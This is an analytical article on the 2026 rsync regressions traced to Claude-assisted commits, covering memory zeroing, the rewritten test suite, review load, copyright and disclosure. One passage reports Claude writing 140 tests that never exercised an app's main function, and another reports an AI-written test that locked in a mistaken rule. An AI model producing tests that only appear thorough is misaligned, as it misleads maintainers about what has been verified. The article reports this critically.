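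No one can know whether Tridgell would have made the same mistake without AI. The best argument that he wouldn't have is that if he had written all the code by hand, he would have spent longer on each operation and might have thought of people like Ana. The commit of 5 May is dated 28 minutes after the one before it. These dates may only reflect when he put his commits in order, but he was clearly changing a lot of delicate code in a short time.

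But programmers had made very similar mistakes in rsync long before they had AI. The bug that Davison fixed in 2006 affected the same options on the same kind of daemon, and it also came from code that was too strict about `../`. In 2016 Rubson found that rsync's search for similar files in comparison directories failed on daemons with chroot off, although it worked over ssh and with chroot on, according to the report in Samba's bug tracker. Tridgell's 2024 code, which rejected every symlink, was too strict in much the same way.

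Tridgell may never have come across the 2006 bug, because Davison was maintaining rsync by then. But rsync's release notes described Davison's fix, and searching them for `--link-dest` would have turned up a warning about this same mistake.

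## The memory change and the other regressions

Another Claude-assisted change that drew criticism made rsync fill newly allocated memory with zeros. It added three lines and removed three, while the commit behind issue #915 added more than a thousand. The change lasted from version 3.4.2 until 3.4.4.

### What the change did

A C program has to request memory as it runs. It usually calls `malloc`, which returns a block of the requested size without clearing it. The block may still hold data the program stored there earlier, such as a file name or a password. This is harmless as long as the program writes to each part of the block before reading it. The alternative, `calloc`, returns a block filled with zeros.

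Suppose an rsync server keeps Ben's password in a 64-byte block and then releases the block. Later it needs space for the file name `notes.txt`, and `malloc` returns the same block. The name covers the first few bytes, but the rest still holds part of the password. If a bug makes rsync send all 64 bytes to Ana, she receives the end of Ben's password. With `calloc`, she would receive the name and zeros.

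Most of rsync requests memory through a function called `my_alloc()`. Until April 2026 it contained these lines:

```c
if (!ptr)
    ptr = malloc(num * size);
else if (ptr == do_calloc)
    ptr = calloc(num, size);
else
    ptr = realloc(ptr, num * size);
```

The rest of the program could therefore choose. Code that needed zeros passed the special value `do_calloc`, and code that just needed a new block got one from `malloc`. (The last case, `realloc`, resizes an existing block.) The new version removed the choice by replacing the first four lines with two:

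```c
if (!ptr || ptr == do_calloc)
    ptr = calloc(num, size);
```

The same commit made rsync clear the new part of certain lists whenever it enlarged them, since `realloc` doesn't do that.

Tridgell (2026) committed *zero all new memory from allocations* on 22 April, six days before the release of 3.4.2, and credited Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. He wrote that zeroing would give "more predictable behaviour" if a bug ever made rsync read memory that it had not filled in. He had probably just dealt with such a bug, since about an hour earlier he had fixed the extended-attributes bug, which could make rsync sort entries beyond the end of a list. The release notes for 3.4.2 list the two changes as pull requests 875 and 876.

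The safety argument is sound. According to rsync's change log, version 3.5.0 fixed a fault that could leave one unfilled byte in a file name sent to another computer's shell, the program that runs typed commands. That byte could be anything with `malloc` but would always be zero with `calloc`, so the fault would at least behave the same way every time.

Zeroing doesn't help, though, when a program reads past the end of a block or keeps using a block it has released. It can also hide bugs from Valgrind, a tool that warns programmers when a program relies on memory it never filled in, because Valgrind treats memory zeroed by `calloc` as already filled in. Tridgell's next pull request, number 877, added a test runner that supports Valgrind.

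### What zeroing costs

Clearing memory takes time, but `calloc` can often skip this step for large blocks. The operating system already clears memory before giving it to a program, so that one program can't read another's data. When a program requests a large block, the C library usually gets fresh memory from the operating system, so `calloc` doesn't need to clear it again. In a test in *why does calloc exist*, allocating and releasing one gibibyte took 3.44 milliseconds with `calloc` and 365 milliseconds with `malloc` followed by clearing the block manually. In glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, "large" normally means more than 128 kibibytes.

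`calloc` has to clear smaller blocks itself, and it generally also has to clear memory that the program has used before. This affects programs most when they request many modest blocks and use only a little of each.

Rsync has been such a program. Makovička (2021), in *[PATCH] Reduce memory usage* investigated why it needed over 100 megabytes to back up a laptop. At the peak, arrays of pointers took up 135 megabytes. These pointers record where rsync keeps its information about each file, and the information itself took up only 1.5 megabytes. Rsync used to make one long list of files, and after it switched to many short lists, it still reserved a lot of space for each one. Makovička proposed a patch, so the proportions may have been different by 2026.

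Reserved space that a program never touches can take up almost no physical memory, because the operating system supplies memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and waits until the program first writes to a page. Clearing a page by hand means writing to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rsync reserves room for 4,096 pointers in each list, at 8 bytes each, and that most of Ana's directories contain about ten files. Each list occupies eight pages, but rsync only needs to write to one. A thousand lists would use about 4 megabytes without clearing and 32 megabytes if `calloc` cleared every page, so three new lines of code could make a noticeable difference to a large backup.

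### Issue #959 and the withdrawal

The project withdrew the zeroing change in 3.4.4 to fix issue #959, which the user guilherme-puida had reported. The change log gives no further explanation. The most likely complaint is that rsync had become slower or used more memory, but that is a guess from how the change worked. The change log doesn't list co-authors, so it is unknown whether the commit that withdrew the change also lists Claude as a co-author.

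Some people got the change without installing 3.4.2. Debian's *rsync 3.2.7 1+deb12u5.debdiff* shows that the security update of 20 May added it to version 3.2.7, which dates from 2022, although the change didn't fix any of the vulnerabilities listed in the update. Users who had stayed on an old version for stability got an optional precaution along with the urgent fixes.

### Was it a typical AI mistake?

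On Hacker News, one commenter called the change "a good example of what slips through LLM attention" (LLMs are large language models, such as Claude). The commenter argued that it switched every allocation to `calloc` "as if it is a strict upgrade", even though zeroing large and recursive allocations takes substantial resources. On this view, an AI model readily suggests a change that sounds safer, and a programmer enthusiastic about AI accepts it without considering the drawbacks.

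The criticism is partly right. Tridgell's commit message mentions the benefit of zeroing memory but no drawbacks, and the commit includes no measurements. The old code let each part of rsync choose whether to zero its memory, and someone should have asked why before removing that choice. But the commenter was wrong to single out large allocations, at least when the memory comes fresh from the operating system.

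Showing that the mistake is typical of AI is harder, because programmers were making the same trade-off long before they used AI to write code. In about 2014, the developers of Samhain, a program that watches computers for intruders, replaced `malloc` with `calloc` in a change that touched 21 files (*Changeset 454*). In November 2020, the developers of BIRD, which routes internet traffic, discussed making zeroed memory their default. Toke (2020) pointed out that some of the code already cleared its own memory, which would then be cleared twice, but didn't think this would matter much.

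The closest parallel is in glibc, where even a developer who worked on the C library overlooked the cost of clearing memory. The developer simplified `calloc` and, as they later admitted, forgot that some memory arrives from the operating system already cleared. Other developers objected, and on 3 March 2014 O'Donell (2014) withdrew the simplification so that the discussion could continue.

This makes the mistake alone poor evidence of AI authorship, though Claude may still have proposed the rsync change and missed its side effects. The charge of vibe coding is also weaker here than for the big security commits, since anyone can read six changed lines in a minute. Tridgell most likely read them and agreed. The BIRD developers asked what else the change would affect, but Tridgell's commit message doesn't show that he did.

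### The other faults repaired in 3.4.4

Tridgell announced that 3.4.4 contained "just fixes for the regressions that 3.4.3 introduced", but the zeroing change came from 3.4.2, and some of the other faults were even older. The table omits the zeroing change, issue #915, and a few small fixes that have no issue number.

| Issue | What failed | Who was affected | Where it came from | Claude-assisted commit? |
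|---|---|---|---|---|
| #897 | The daemon could not send any files | Servers offering the whole disk as a module, with chroot off | 3.4.3 | Yes |
| #924, #905, #900, #904 | rsync would not build | People building it on Linux systems without the file that describes `openat2` | 3.4.3 | Yes |
| #896 | rsync would not build | Systems without two newer functions for creating special files | Very probably 3.4.3 | Very probably |
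| #910 | rsync rejected the entry that stands for a missing file | Users of `--delete-missing-args` | Unknown | Unknown |
| #880 | A trial run of copying one file into a directory that did not exist yet | Users of `--mkpath` with `--dry-run` | Probably older than 3.4.3 | Unknown |
| #829 | The daemon left unwanted backslashes in options | People sending a daemon options with special characters | Older than 3.4.3 | Almost certainly not |
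| #951 | Compression mishandled data that matched the old copy | Unknown, beyond users of compression | Unknown | Unknown |
| #724, #725 | Resumed transfers never finished | Users of `--partial-dir` with an absolute path | 3.4.0 | No |
| None | The receiving side crashed | Nobody using an official release | A commit made after 3.4.3 | Yes |

Three of these nine faults can be traced to Claude-assisted commits, and #896 very probably can too. The zeroing change and #915 bring the total to five, or six with #896. Counting bug reports instead of faults would give a higher total, because the `openat2` build failure alone has four reports.

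The evidence for #897 is unusually direct, because Tridgell (2026), in *receiver*, reproduced both the repair and the commit that had made it necessary. That commit, which is dated 1 March 2026 and credits Claude Opus 4.6, was meant to guard against symlink races. It joined the parts of a file's path and passed the result to `secure_relative_open()`, which accepts only relative paths. If the module was the whole disk, the joined path began with a slash, so the function refused it and the daemon could not send anything until the repair removed the slash.

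The link to Claude is less certain for #896. In 3.4.3, while fixing the symlink vulnerabilities, Tridgell switched rsync to newer functions for creating special files. Most of these replacements are in a 5 May commit that credits Claude. Version 3.4.4 restored the old method for systems that lack the newer functions.

Issue numbers help date two of the other faults because GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single series. Issue 829 falls between two pull requests that went into 3.4.2, so somebody reported that fault before any release contained a Claude-assisted commit. Issue 880 comes right after the pull request that prepared the 3.4.2 release notes, so it very likely predates 3.4.3, but 3.4.2 could still have introduced the fault.

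The great majority of commits in 3.4.3 name Claude, so most faults that began with that release would trace back to a Claude-assisted commit even if Claude had no effect on the number of faults. The count of five or six therefore doesn't by itself show that Claude made the release worse.

### A repair that caused a crash

The last two rows of the table are related. Rsync's `--partial-dir` option names a directory for half-finished files, so that an interrupted transfer can resume. Suppose Ana gives the full path `/backup/partial`, and her connection drops while she is copying a large video. When she tries again, her laptop sends only the missing parts, and rsync puts them in the right places. But `secure_relative_open()` rejects full paths, so rsync can't open the half-finished video to include it in the final check. It computes the wrong checksum, using only the new parts, and reports "failed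 verification". The complete video stays in `/backup/partial`, and verification fails again every time she runs the command.

This fault came from Tridgell's 2024 code, which doesn't credit Claude. He fixed it on 24 May 2026 in a commit that credits Claude. The fix worked, but as a precaution the commit also added the "no basis file" error that Edwards encountered. This error stops rsync and prints the file's name when the receiving side has no old copy of the file open.

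Sometimes rsync has a good reason not to have an old copy open. If it can't write to the destination directory, for example, it still has to receive and discard the data already on its way. At that point it has no file name to print, and trying to print one crashed the program. A contributor called pterror explained the mistake and fixed it on 5 June, before 3.4.4 came out.

The precaution and the zeroing change were both optional safeguards added for sensible reasons. Each failed to account for something rsync does in ordinary use, and both credit Claude. That fits the critics' picture of AI-assisted work fairly well. But the 2024 code that stranded Ana's video had the same weakness, and Tridgell seems to have written it without Claude.

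Rsync 3.4.4 still had at least one over-strict check. It refused any piece of uncompressed data above a fixed size because, according to a comment in the code, a larger piece could overflow a block of memory. This blocked legitimate transfers from some other software that exchanges files with rsync, including the acrosync library, which sends larger pieces. AlmaLinux's *Rebase of rsync to 3.4.4* includes a patch that removes the check. According to a new comment in the patch, rsync reads each piece in portions small enough to fit, so the overflow could not happen. The commit that introduced the check isn't identified in the patch, so Claude's part in it is unknown.

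## The rewritten test suite

Rsync's automatic tests missed the faults in 3.4.3, and Tridgell replaced the tests before the end of May. Dwyer reports that pull request #903 replaced 45 shell test scripts with 95 test files in Python. Sibaud (2026), in *Debian, IA, vibe coding & rsync*, says that Tridgell had help from AI with the rewrite. Some critics found this more worrying than the code changes, because Tridgell was using AI to replace tests that might have caught AI's mistakes.

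### What the tests are for

Rsync's test suite is a collection of small programs that run rsync and check what it did. *ssh basic* (Hands and Pool, 2001) is a typical old test. It creates some files, uses rsync to copy them over ssh to another directory on the same computer, and compares the two directories. If the computer doesn't allow ssh connections to itself, the script skips the test instead of reporting a failure.

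The test suite is meant to prevent regressions, according to rsync's *README.testsuite*. Somebody who changes how rsync opens files can't test by hand every option that opens a file, but a test suite can check many of them in one run. But it only covers situations that somebody thought of, which is why the old `--link-dest` test missed issue #915.

### Why replacing them is risky

There is usually nothing to catch a mistake in a test, so a test that checks too little will pass.

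Suppose a test makes a backup on Sunday and another on Monday with `--link-dest`, and then checks the two copies of `notes.txt`. In Python, the checks might look like this:

```python
assert monday.read_bytes() == sunday.read_bytes()
assert monday.stat().st_ino == sunday.stat().st_ino
```

The first line checks that the copies have the same contents. The second checks that they are the same data on the disk, which means rsync made a hard link. A rewritten test without the second line would pass even if rsync had the bug from issue #915, because that bug produces correct copies that waste disk space.

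AI tools can make this kind of mistake on a large scale. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an app whose main purpose is to let people publish posts. Claude had written 140 tests for it, including 33 for "tour crews" and 25 for "song battles", but none submitted a post through the page that people use. Tests that needed a post to like or bookmark sent one straight to the server. Meiklejohn had asked for tests several times and put the request in bold in the project's instructions.

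The increase from 45 files to 95 doesn't prove that rsync's new tests are better. The starting figure is also uncertain, because Tridgell reported 47 passing tests on 30 April and version 3.4.3 added at least nine more.

The safe way to replace a test suite is to run both versions for a while. Both should pass on a working program. The programmer then breaks the program on purpose, in many ways, and checks that the new tests catch everything the old ones did. Rsync already had a command that could help with this, `make installcheck`. According to the README, it tests an installed copy of rsync, and the README suggests using it to run new tests on an old version.

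### How Tridgell explains the rewrite

Tridgell wanted better tests because he expected to change a lot of code. They came first in the list of defences that OSNews quotes from his blog post. He also wrote that he had thought it a good idea to build the core of the new suite in public first, probably meaning before the next round of security fixes, which had to stay secret until their release. After the angry reaction, he wondered whether he had been wrong.

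He had been working on the tests since April. Version 3.4.2 replaced the program that runs them. According to the rsync change log, the new program is about seven times faster on typical hardware because it can run several tests at once. Version 3.4.3 added tests for the security holes, along with automatic test runs on OpenBSD, NetBSD and two older versions of Linux.

*Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* says that Tridgell used Claude to help write test suites, add extra protections and work through the security backlog. He insists that he was cautious throughout.

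### Did the rewrite let the 3.4.3 bugs through?

Pull request #903 came too late to have done so. NewReleases' *github RsyncProject/rsync v3.4.3* lists the pull requests in the release, and #903 isn't among them. The highest number listed is #895, which contains the security fixes. The change log confirms that #903 wasn't in the release, because the tests listed there as new in 3.4.3 are still shell scripts. Going by its number, #903 also came after issues #897 and #900, which report faults in 3.4.3.

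Before 3.4.3, Tridgell had replaced the program that runs the tests, a change NewReleases lists under version 3.4.2 as pull request #877. A faulty runner could have hidden failures. But someone who followed the argument online ran the tests from 3.4.1, the last release without Claude-assisted commits, on the 3.4.3 program, and they all passed. This is one person's report, and some tests may have been skipped on that computer, but it contradicts a claim made at the time that the original tests would have caught several of the regressions.

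It also matches what the project found. Tridgell wrote that neither the existing tests nor his own manual testing covered the cases that broke, and the announcement of 3.4.4 on the rsync website gives the same explanation. Tridgell and his colleagues have an interest in blaming the tests rather than the code, but the independent run supports their explanation.

Some of Tridgell's defenders made the opposite mistake. In glyph's thread, *Sigh. OK*, a user called airlied suggested that Tridgell might have written the faulty patch himself, in a hurry, and used AI only afterwards to improve the tests. mawhrin replied that this was "simply not true" and pointed to commits that fixed security holes directly. The Claude-assisted commit behind issue #915 shows that mawhrin was right. Sibaud's statement that the regressions turned out not to be linked to AI is therefore too strong.

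### Should he have kept the old tests?

On Hacker News, mort96 called the replacement "ballsy" and argued that anyone who used Claude heavily to write code would want to rely on an existing test suite to catch Claude's mistakes.

This is a good argument because the old tests were independent. Programmers wrote many of them years before Claude existed, so its misunderstandings couldn't have influenced those tests. When the same person or AI tool writes both a program and its tests, one wrong idea can end up in both. This had already happened in rsync, where the 5 May commit came with a test that required the mistaken rejection of `..`. The most obvious fix for the bug would have made that test fail, as if the fix had broken something.

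But a human programmer who writes both can easily make the same mistake. The old tests were also still in place for 3.4.3 and missed its regressions, so keeping them unchanged would not have been enough. They remained available after Tridgell removed them because GitHub keeps every earlier version of the project, so somebody could still run the 3.4.1 tests on 3.4.3.

None of this explains why Tridgell couldn't have kept both test suites for a few months. Maintaining two is tedious, but the old one was already written and could have run automatically alongside the new one. Neither Dwyer nor the 3.4.4 announcement mentions him systematically comparing the two before he switched. Without such a comparison, nobody can be sure that the new tests catch everything the old ones did. So mort96 was right about the principle, even though the switch did no harm to 3.4.3.

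Some users had talked of moving to openrsync, a separate version of rsync written by the OpenBSD team, and Tridgell invited them to run his new tests on it first. In a passage that Sibaud quotes, he wrote that he had run them himself and openrsync failed 85 of the 98. These failures show that most of the tests can fail, which a useless test might not, but they don't show that the tests check the right things, since openrsync could fail many of them just by lacking an option or wording a message differently.

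Critics also complained about how the new tests were written. One said that every script redefined the same basic functions. A programmer who looked through the scripts replied that fewer than half define any functions, and that most of the basic ones come from a shared file. The programmer did find some duplication that could be cleaned up. Duplication makes tests harder to maintain, but they can still catch bugs.

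### Was it vibe coding?

Simon Willison once clearly distinguished vibe coding from ordinary programming with AI. In *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, Lemmer-Webber (2026) quotes his rule that he wouldn't commit code unless he could explain exactly what it does to somebody else. Willison wrote that it doesn't matter that an AI model produced the code if a programmer has reviewed, tested and understood it. About a year later, he admitted that he no longer reviewed every line because the tools had become so reliable, and that he felt guilty about it.

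Lemmer-Webber thinks most people who use these tools slide the same way, because AI writes code much faster than anyone can read it. Ryabitsev-Prime, who praised Tridgell's post, similarly worried that programmers are starting to depend on code they don't have time to understand fully.

Careful reading can also miss bugs. Lemmer-Webber describes an experiment in which Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner hid three bugs in about 100 lines of a voting machine program and asked four experienced reviewers to search those lines for bugs. In about 20 hours of combined work, all four found the easiest bug, one found the second, and nobody found the third. Yee and Wagner chose bugs that a dishonest insider might plant, so accidental ones may be easier to spot. Still, the 5 May commit added more than a thousand lines, and Tridgell could have read every one and missed the problem with `../01`.

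The regressions therefore can't show whether Tridgell was vibe coding. glyph, one of his harshest critics, assumed he had been careful. According to glyph, sceptics had warned that AI produces faults that are hard to spot "even if you're careful", and Tridgell proved them right. That is a serious criticism of AI-assisted programming, but it is different from accusing him of vibe coding.

The work that led up to each commit would be better evidence, since the finished commits contain only traces of it. If Tridgell had kept Claude's first drafts, anyone could see how much he changed or rejected. His conversations with Claude would show whether he asked it to explain its choices, and whether he designed the tests himself or just asked for more of them.

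Those traces are mixed. The clear message and manual checks in the commit of 30 April look like the work of somebody who understood the code, but the misplaced comment in the same commit and the inaccurate message on the commit of 31 December do not. Tridgell was probably doing real engineering with AI's help but reviewing some of the work too quickly.

Anyone can check the new tests more directly, without knowing how he worked, by putting an old bug back into rsync and seeing whether a test fails. The project later did this for each of the 33 security holes it closed in 3.5.0. To find out whether the rewrite lost any coverage, someone would need to do the same for the bugs the old shell scripts could catch.

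## The GitHub issue and the arguments on each side

On 30 May 2026 someone opened issue #929 on rsync's GitHub page, with the title "Please Do Not Vibe Fuck Up This Software" and a screenshot of Jeremiah Fieldhaven's Mastodon post. The issue included no failing command, error message or system details. It drew more attention than the entries on either side of it, which dealt with an actual fault. JetAppsClark reported in #928 that rsync no longer found earlier backups, and #930 is the fix that Edwards wrote with Claude.

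The GitHub issue had 329 comments when *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* appeared in early June. A link to the issue reached the top of Hacker News, where Dwyer counted 385 more comments, and people on Lobsters debated it too. An OSNews reader pointed out that rsync's GitHub page has a separate area for discussions, which would have kept the argument out of the list where Tridgell looks for bugs.

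The comments ranged from thoughtful to abusive. One user posted drawings of themselves as a My Little Pony character strangling a "project janitor" for committing vibe-coded changes. The June analysis describes this as one of several threats against Tridgell. In his blog post, he joked that many people seemed to want him "hung up by my toe nails and flogged". Otherwise, according to Dwyer, he ignored the abuse and kept working.

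Sibaud reports that on 29 May, a day before #929, somebody asked Debian to consider going back to a "pre-LLM version" of rsync. This complaint was more practical than the screenshot in #929 because it made a request that Debian could accept or refuse.

### Should finished software be left alone?

Many critics thought rsync should have changed as little as possible. Their argument runs like this:

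1. rsync already did what its users needed.
2. Any change to a working program may break something.
3. A maintainer should therefore change such a program only when necessary, and then as little as possible.
4. Tridgell changed much more than was necessary, so he put people's backups at risk for no good reason.

Thom Holwerda of OSNews and fao_ on Hacker News made similar arguments. fao_ said that a "very stable, well trusted tool" had immediately started to get worse.

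The second premise is true of rsync. Stapelberg traces the worst of the security holes fixed in January 2025, which scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, to a commit from September 2022. That commit, an ordinary improvement made without AI, added support for newer, longer checksums. Part of the program still set aside only 16 bytes for a checksum, while the new ones could take up 64, so an attacker could write up to 48 bytes into memory that rsync was using for something else.

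But the same example undermines the first premise. For more than two years, people thought of rsync as finished while it contained this hole. Combined with a second flaw, the hole let anyone who could download files anonymously from a server run their own programs there. Rsync copied files but lacked the security its users also needed.

Tridgell's defenders argued that the security holes had forced the changes. On Lobsters, jbert wrote that AI tools had led to more known security holes, which required more changes than usual, which caused more regressions than usual. On this account, AI contributed to the broken backups mainly by finding holes. Tridgell made a similar argument, acknowledging the regressions in 3.4.3 but saying he had deliberately put security fixes ahead of compatibility in unusual cases.

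Critics can fairly object that the security holes didn't require filling all new memory with zeros or replacing the test suite that spring. Tridgell could have published the security fixes alone and left the rest for later. That would have spared people the memory change, but not the loss of earlier backups in issue #915, because the commit that caused #915 was itself a security fix. His description of the broken cases as unusual is also too generous, since keeping dated backups side by side is very common.

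So the broad argument fails, but a maintainer who has to make risky changes in a hurry should still avoid making optional ones at the same time.

### Can one person review that much code?

Another argument is about the speed of AI:

1. Changes to a program like rsync are safe only if somebody who understands it reads them closely.
2. AI writes code much faster than anyone can read it closely.
3. Tridgell does nearly all of the work on rsync himself.
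4. He therefore can't review everything that AI writes for him.

The third premise is correct. Dwyer found that Tridgell had made 110 of about 130 commits in the preceding twelve months. One person often makes most of the commits to an open-source project. Someone who counted three months of commits to several similar programs found that the top contributor had made 99% of the commits to rsync, 93% to restic (a backup program) and 87.5% to rclone (which copies files to online storage).

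The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though, because a maintainer doesn't have to accept code as fast as AI can write it. Tridgell could have asked Claude for fifty lines at a time and spent an hour on each batch. But people may not actually work like that. Dwyer thought Tridgell's record had probably earned him the benefit of the doubt. Holwerda replied, in effect, that talented programmers get carried away too.

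The most convincing account of how this happens came from cyphar, who wrote `openat2`, the Linux feature that rsync now uses to stay inside a directory. cyphar didn't really blame Tridgell, arguing that a programmer who has been discussing a change with an AI model already knows what the code is supposed to do and finds it very hard to read it as if a stranger had sent it. For that reason, cyphar mostly uses AI to review code or write tests. Someone who writes code by hand has to think about each awkward case, and cyphar doubts that reading finished code can replace this.

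### Had the critics read the code?

Defenders often said that the critics had never looked at the code, and this was plainly true of many critics. In the FreeBSD forum thread *RIP rsync [AI Slop]*, one person was still looking for a version of Linux on which someone had confirmed the backup failure, but was already "alarmed enough that Claude is involved". On Hacker News, fao_ cited a list of regressions posted as an issue on Timeshift's GitHub page. Another user went through the list and found four real regressions. People had traced two of them to particular commits, neither of which mentioned Claude.

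But some critics had matched suspect commits with open bug reports. Tiberium's list on Hacker News linked one commit to #897, the bug that stopped some servers from sending any files, and another to both #896 and #915. The repairs in 3.4.4 later supported these matches.

amluto read the commit that Tiberium had linked to #915 and found several faults:

- The names are misleading. In Unix programming, a function whose name ends in "at" works from a directory that the caller supplies. The new functions end in `_at`, but the code that calls them supplies no directory. One of them is called `do_utimensat_at`.
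- Part of the code deals with paths that contain `..`, but no comment explains what the function guarantees to the code that uses it.
- If one of the new, safer functions receives no path at all, it passes the job to the older, less safe function.
- It does the same with any path that begins with a slash.

The last two matter most, because a programmer who calls the safe function expects protection and may not get it. But amluto didn't demonstrate an attack, so these are signs of careless design rather than proven security holes.

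cyphar found a few more bugs and proposed fixes for them in pull request #939. The ban on `..`, in cyphar's view, didn't make sense. Suppose Ana has a directory called `photos`, which contains a symlink called `up` that points to `..`. The paths `photos/../notes.txt` and `photos/up/notes.txt` lead to the same file, and both stay inside her backup. A rule that looks for two dots in the text refuses the first path and lets the second through. `openat2` makes the rule unnecessary, because the operating system checks where each path really leads.

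cyphar suspected that Claude had invented the rule for the sake of "consistency". amluto thought it likelier that Claude had found the same assumption elsewhere in the program and extended it. amluto's guess fits the history better, since Tridgell's function from 2024 already refused `..` in the path to a file. cyphar allowed for this possibility, and added that it was hard to know without Tridgell's conversations with Claude.

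These reviews are much better evidence than the screenshot, but they support a milder charge than vibe coding. Both reviewers thought highly of Tridgell or declined to blame him, and both thought that working with AI had led a good programmer to accept code he would normally have questioned.

### What do maintainers and users owe each other?

Some people thought users had no business objecting at all. The argument that they did can be put this way:

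1. People rely on rsync to protect their data, and they suffer if it fails.
2. The way a maintainer writes and checks code affects how likely it is to fail.
3. People may object to something that puts them at risk, even if they haven't paid for it.
4. Users may therefore object to Tridgell's use of AI.

One commenter on #929 compared rsync to free soup for the homeless and said that giving it away doesn't entitle the cook to piss in it. In a Hacker News thread titled *Openrsync*, about the OpenBSD team's version of rsync, triggis argued that people should identify projects that are starting to vibe code and tell the maintainers what they think. applfanboysbgon took the opposite view, replying that "volunteer maintainers owe you literally not a single goddamn thing" and that anyone who disliked the program could fork it (copy the code and develop it separately). teddyh called this "technically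 true" but answered, "I also do not owe them my silence."

These last two positions are compatible, because Tridgell can ignore his users and they can still criticise him. They have no right to make him comply, or to fill his bug tracker until he does. Fieldhaven's post is a good example of fair criticism because it named the version, the option that failed and an older version that worked. stsquad objected to harassing developers "because you think they are doing it wrong".

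Telling people to fork rsync is less helpful than it sounds, because a fork would also need somebody to deal with the many security reports that led Tridgell to use AI in the first place. But this workload also counts against the critics, who were asking a retired volunteer either to spend much more of his time doing the same work by hand or to do less of it and leave security holes open for longer.

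Funding would help maintainers, though few people in the dispute offered any. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports a warning from authors writing for the ACM, a society for computing professionals, that AI coding tools are giving maintainers more code to review while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. In a Linux Foundation survey covered by Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

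Pressure on maintainers can also endanger users. One Hacker News commenter brought up xz, a compression program whose maintainer gave in to complaints and let other people help run it. In 2024 it turned out that one of those helpers had hidden a backdoor in the program. The commenter advised maintainers to ignore this kind of pressure and block the people responsible.

### Who owns the code that Claude wrote?

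A few people objected on legal grounds. One Hacker News commenter doubted that a distributor as strict about licences as Debian could go on shipping rsync. The argument has two parts that people often run together:

1. Claude learned to program from other people's code, so it may have copied some of that code into rsync without permission.
2. Only a human being can be an author in copyright law, so Tridgell doesn't own what Claude wrote.
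3. Debian should ship only code that it clearly has permission to share.
4. Debian should therefore keep an older version of rsync and add only security fixes.

The second premise does little to support the conclusion. If nobody owns a piece of code, Debian doesn't need anyone's permission to share it. Tridgell is the one who loses, because rsync's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share their source code, and he can enforce that only for code somebody owns. A company might be able to ignore the licence if it copied forty lines written entirely by Claude, but not if it copied the whole program, because people wrote most of it long before Claude existed.

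Tridgell may own some of the new code. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts alone does not make someone an author, but that a person can own the parts they rewrite and the way they select and arrange the rest. How much rewriting, selecting and arranging Tridgell did is unknown, and other countries may decide differently.

If rsync contained stolen code, Debian couldn't share it, but the commenter didn't identify any copied passage. The risk is greatest when AI reproduces a long, distinctive piece of somebody else's program. Much of the contested code consists of short functions built around rsync's own, so there is less to copy.

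Going back to an older version and adding only the security fixes wouldn't solve the problem either, because many of those fixes are Claude-assisted commits.

### Did honesty draw the blame?

Tridgell credited Claude, although GitHub doesn't require anyone to credit an AI tool and can't reliably detect its use. Critics used those credits to build their case.

There is good evidence that the credits drew much of the blame. Fieldhaven's post counted them, and DeVault complained in March, before any release contained a Claude-assisted commit. When version 3.4.0 broke things in January 2025 and needed a repair the next day, no issue attracted 300 angry comments. The June analysis compares this with the reaction to 3.4.3 and concludes that people were angry about the later release because they had an AI to blame.

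That goes a little too far. People's backups had stopped working, which is upsetting whatever the cause. Holwerda complained partly about the number of changed lines, which anyone could have seen without the credits. A sudden burst of work on a quiet project might well have made people suspect AI in 2026 even if Tridgell had said nothing. The credits probably turned that suspicion into certainty and gave people a number to repeat.

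Other maintainers will learn from this not to disclose their use of AI. Suppose Maria and Tom use Claude in the same way and make the same number of mistakes, but only Maria credits it. When her program breaks, people count her commits and call her work slop, but when Tom's breaks, they report a bug. Users who switch from Maria's program to Tom's to avoid AI will get just as much of it, with less information about where it was used.

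Credits can also go missing when nobody seems to be hiding anything, as when Tridgell reused part of Edwards's patch for issue #915. Without credits, people have to guess how code was written. Under sph's link, jmclnx passed on a claim that Postfix, a mail server, now contained some AI-written code. agwa followed the links and found only that somebody had used AI to look for bugs. jmclnx came to agree and wondered how anyone could tell for sure.

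Crediting AI tools in commits is useful even to people who dislike AI. The credits let people trace five or six of the faults in the spring releases to Claude-assisted commits, and they can help reviewers find code that deserves a second look. But maintainers will keep adding them only if users treat a credit as a reason to read the code, as amluto and cyphar did, rather than as proof that the code is bad.

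### What other projects require

Other projects had already made rules about AI-written code, and they differ on whether to ban it or label it.

Gentoo, a version of Linux that users build from source code, banned contributions made with AI tools in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The ban covers only work on Gentoo itself, so Gentoo can still distribute programs whose own developers use AI, including rsync. In May 2024, NetBSD, a relative of OpenBSD, added a rule that treats AI-written code as "tainted", meaning its copyright is in doubt. Developers need written permission from the project's leaders to commit any.

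The Linux kernel project allows AI-assisted contributions but asks contributors to disclose them with an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI model. A human must sign off on the change and take responsibility for it. Tridgell's practice was close to this. "Assisted-by" is a better label than "Co-Authored-By" because it doesn't suggest that a program shares the responsibility.

Debian's developers voted in July and August 2026, after the rsync dispute, and according to Sibaud chose to allow "responsible" use of generative AI. In September, Debian moved its current release to a newer rsync, the opposite of what the person who asked for a pre-LLM version had wanted.

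Projects have also begun to restrict outsiders. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they have already approved. This reduces the number of bad submissions, but Chiang points out that it doesn't solve the problem of trust, because the malicious versions of xz came from an already trusted account. It wouldn't have helped with rsync either, because the disputed code came from the maintainer. Some of the best help came from outsiders such as Edwards, a newcomer who couldn't have submitted the patch for issue #915 under such a rule.

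### Where unhappy users could go

People who no longer trusted rsync suggested four main alternatives. Openrsync takes up two rows because Apple's edition has more features than OpenBSD's.

| Alternative | Best suited to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| rsync 3.4.1 without later patches | Copying between computers you control | Fixes for the six holes closed in 3.4.3, and for older faults such as the one with symlinks in #715 |
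| openrsync, OpenBSD's edition | Simple copying and mirroring, especially on OpenBSD | `--link-dest`, `--copy-dest`, compression and many other options |
| openrsync, Apple's edition | Macs, which already include it | Some of rsync's options and newer features |
| tar over ssh | Sending a set of files once | Any way to skip files that are already up to date |
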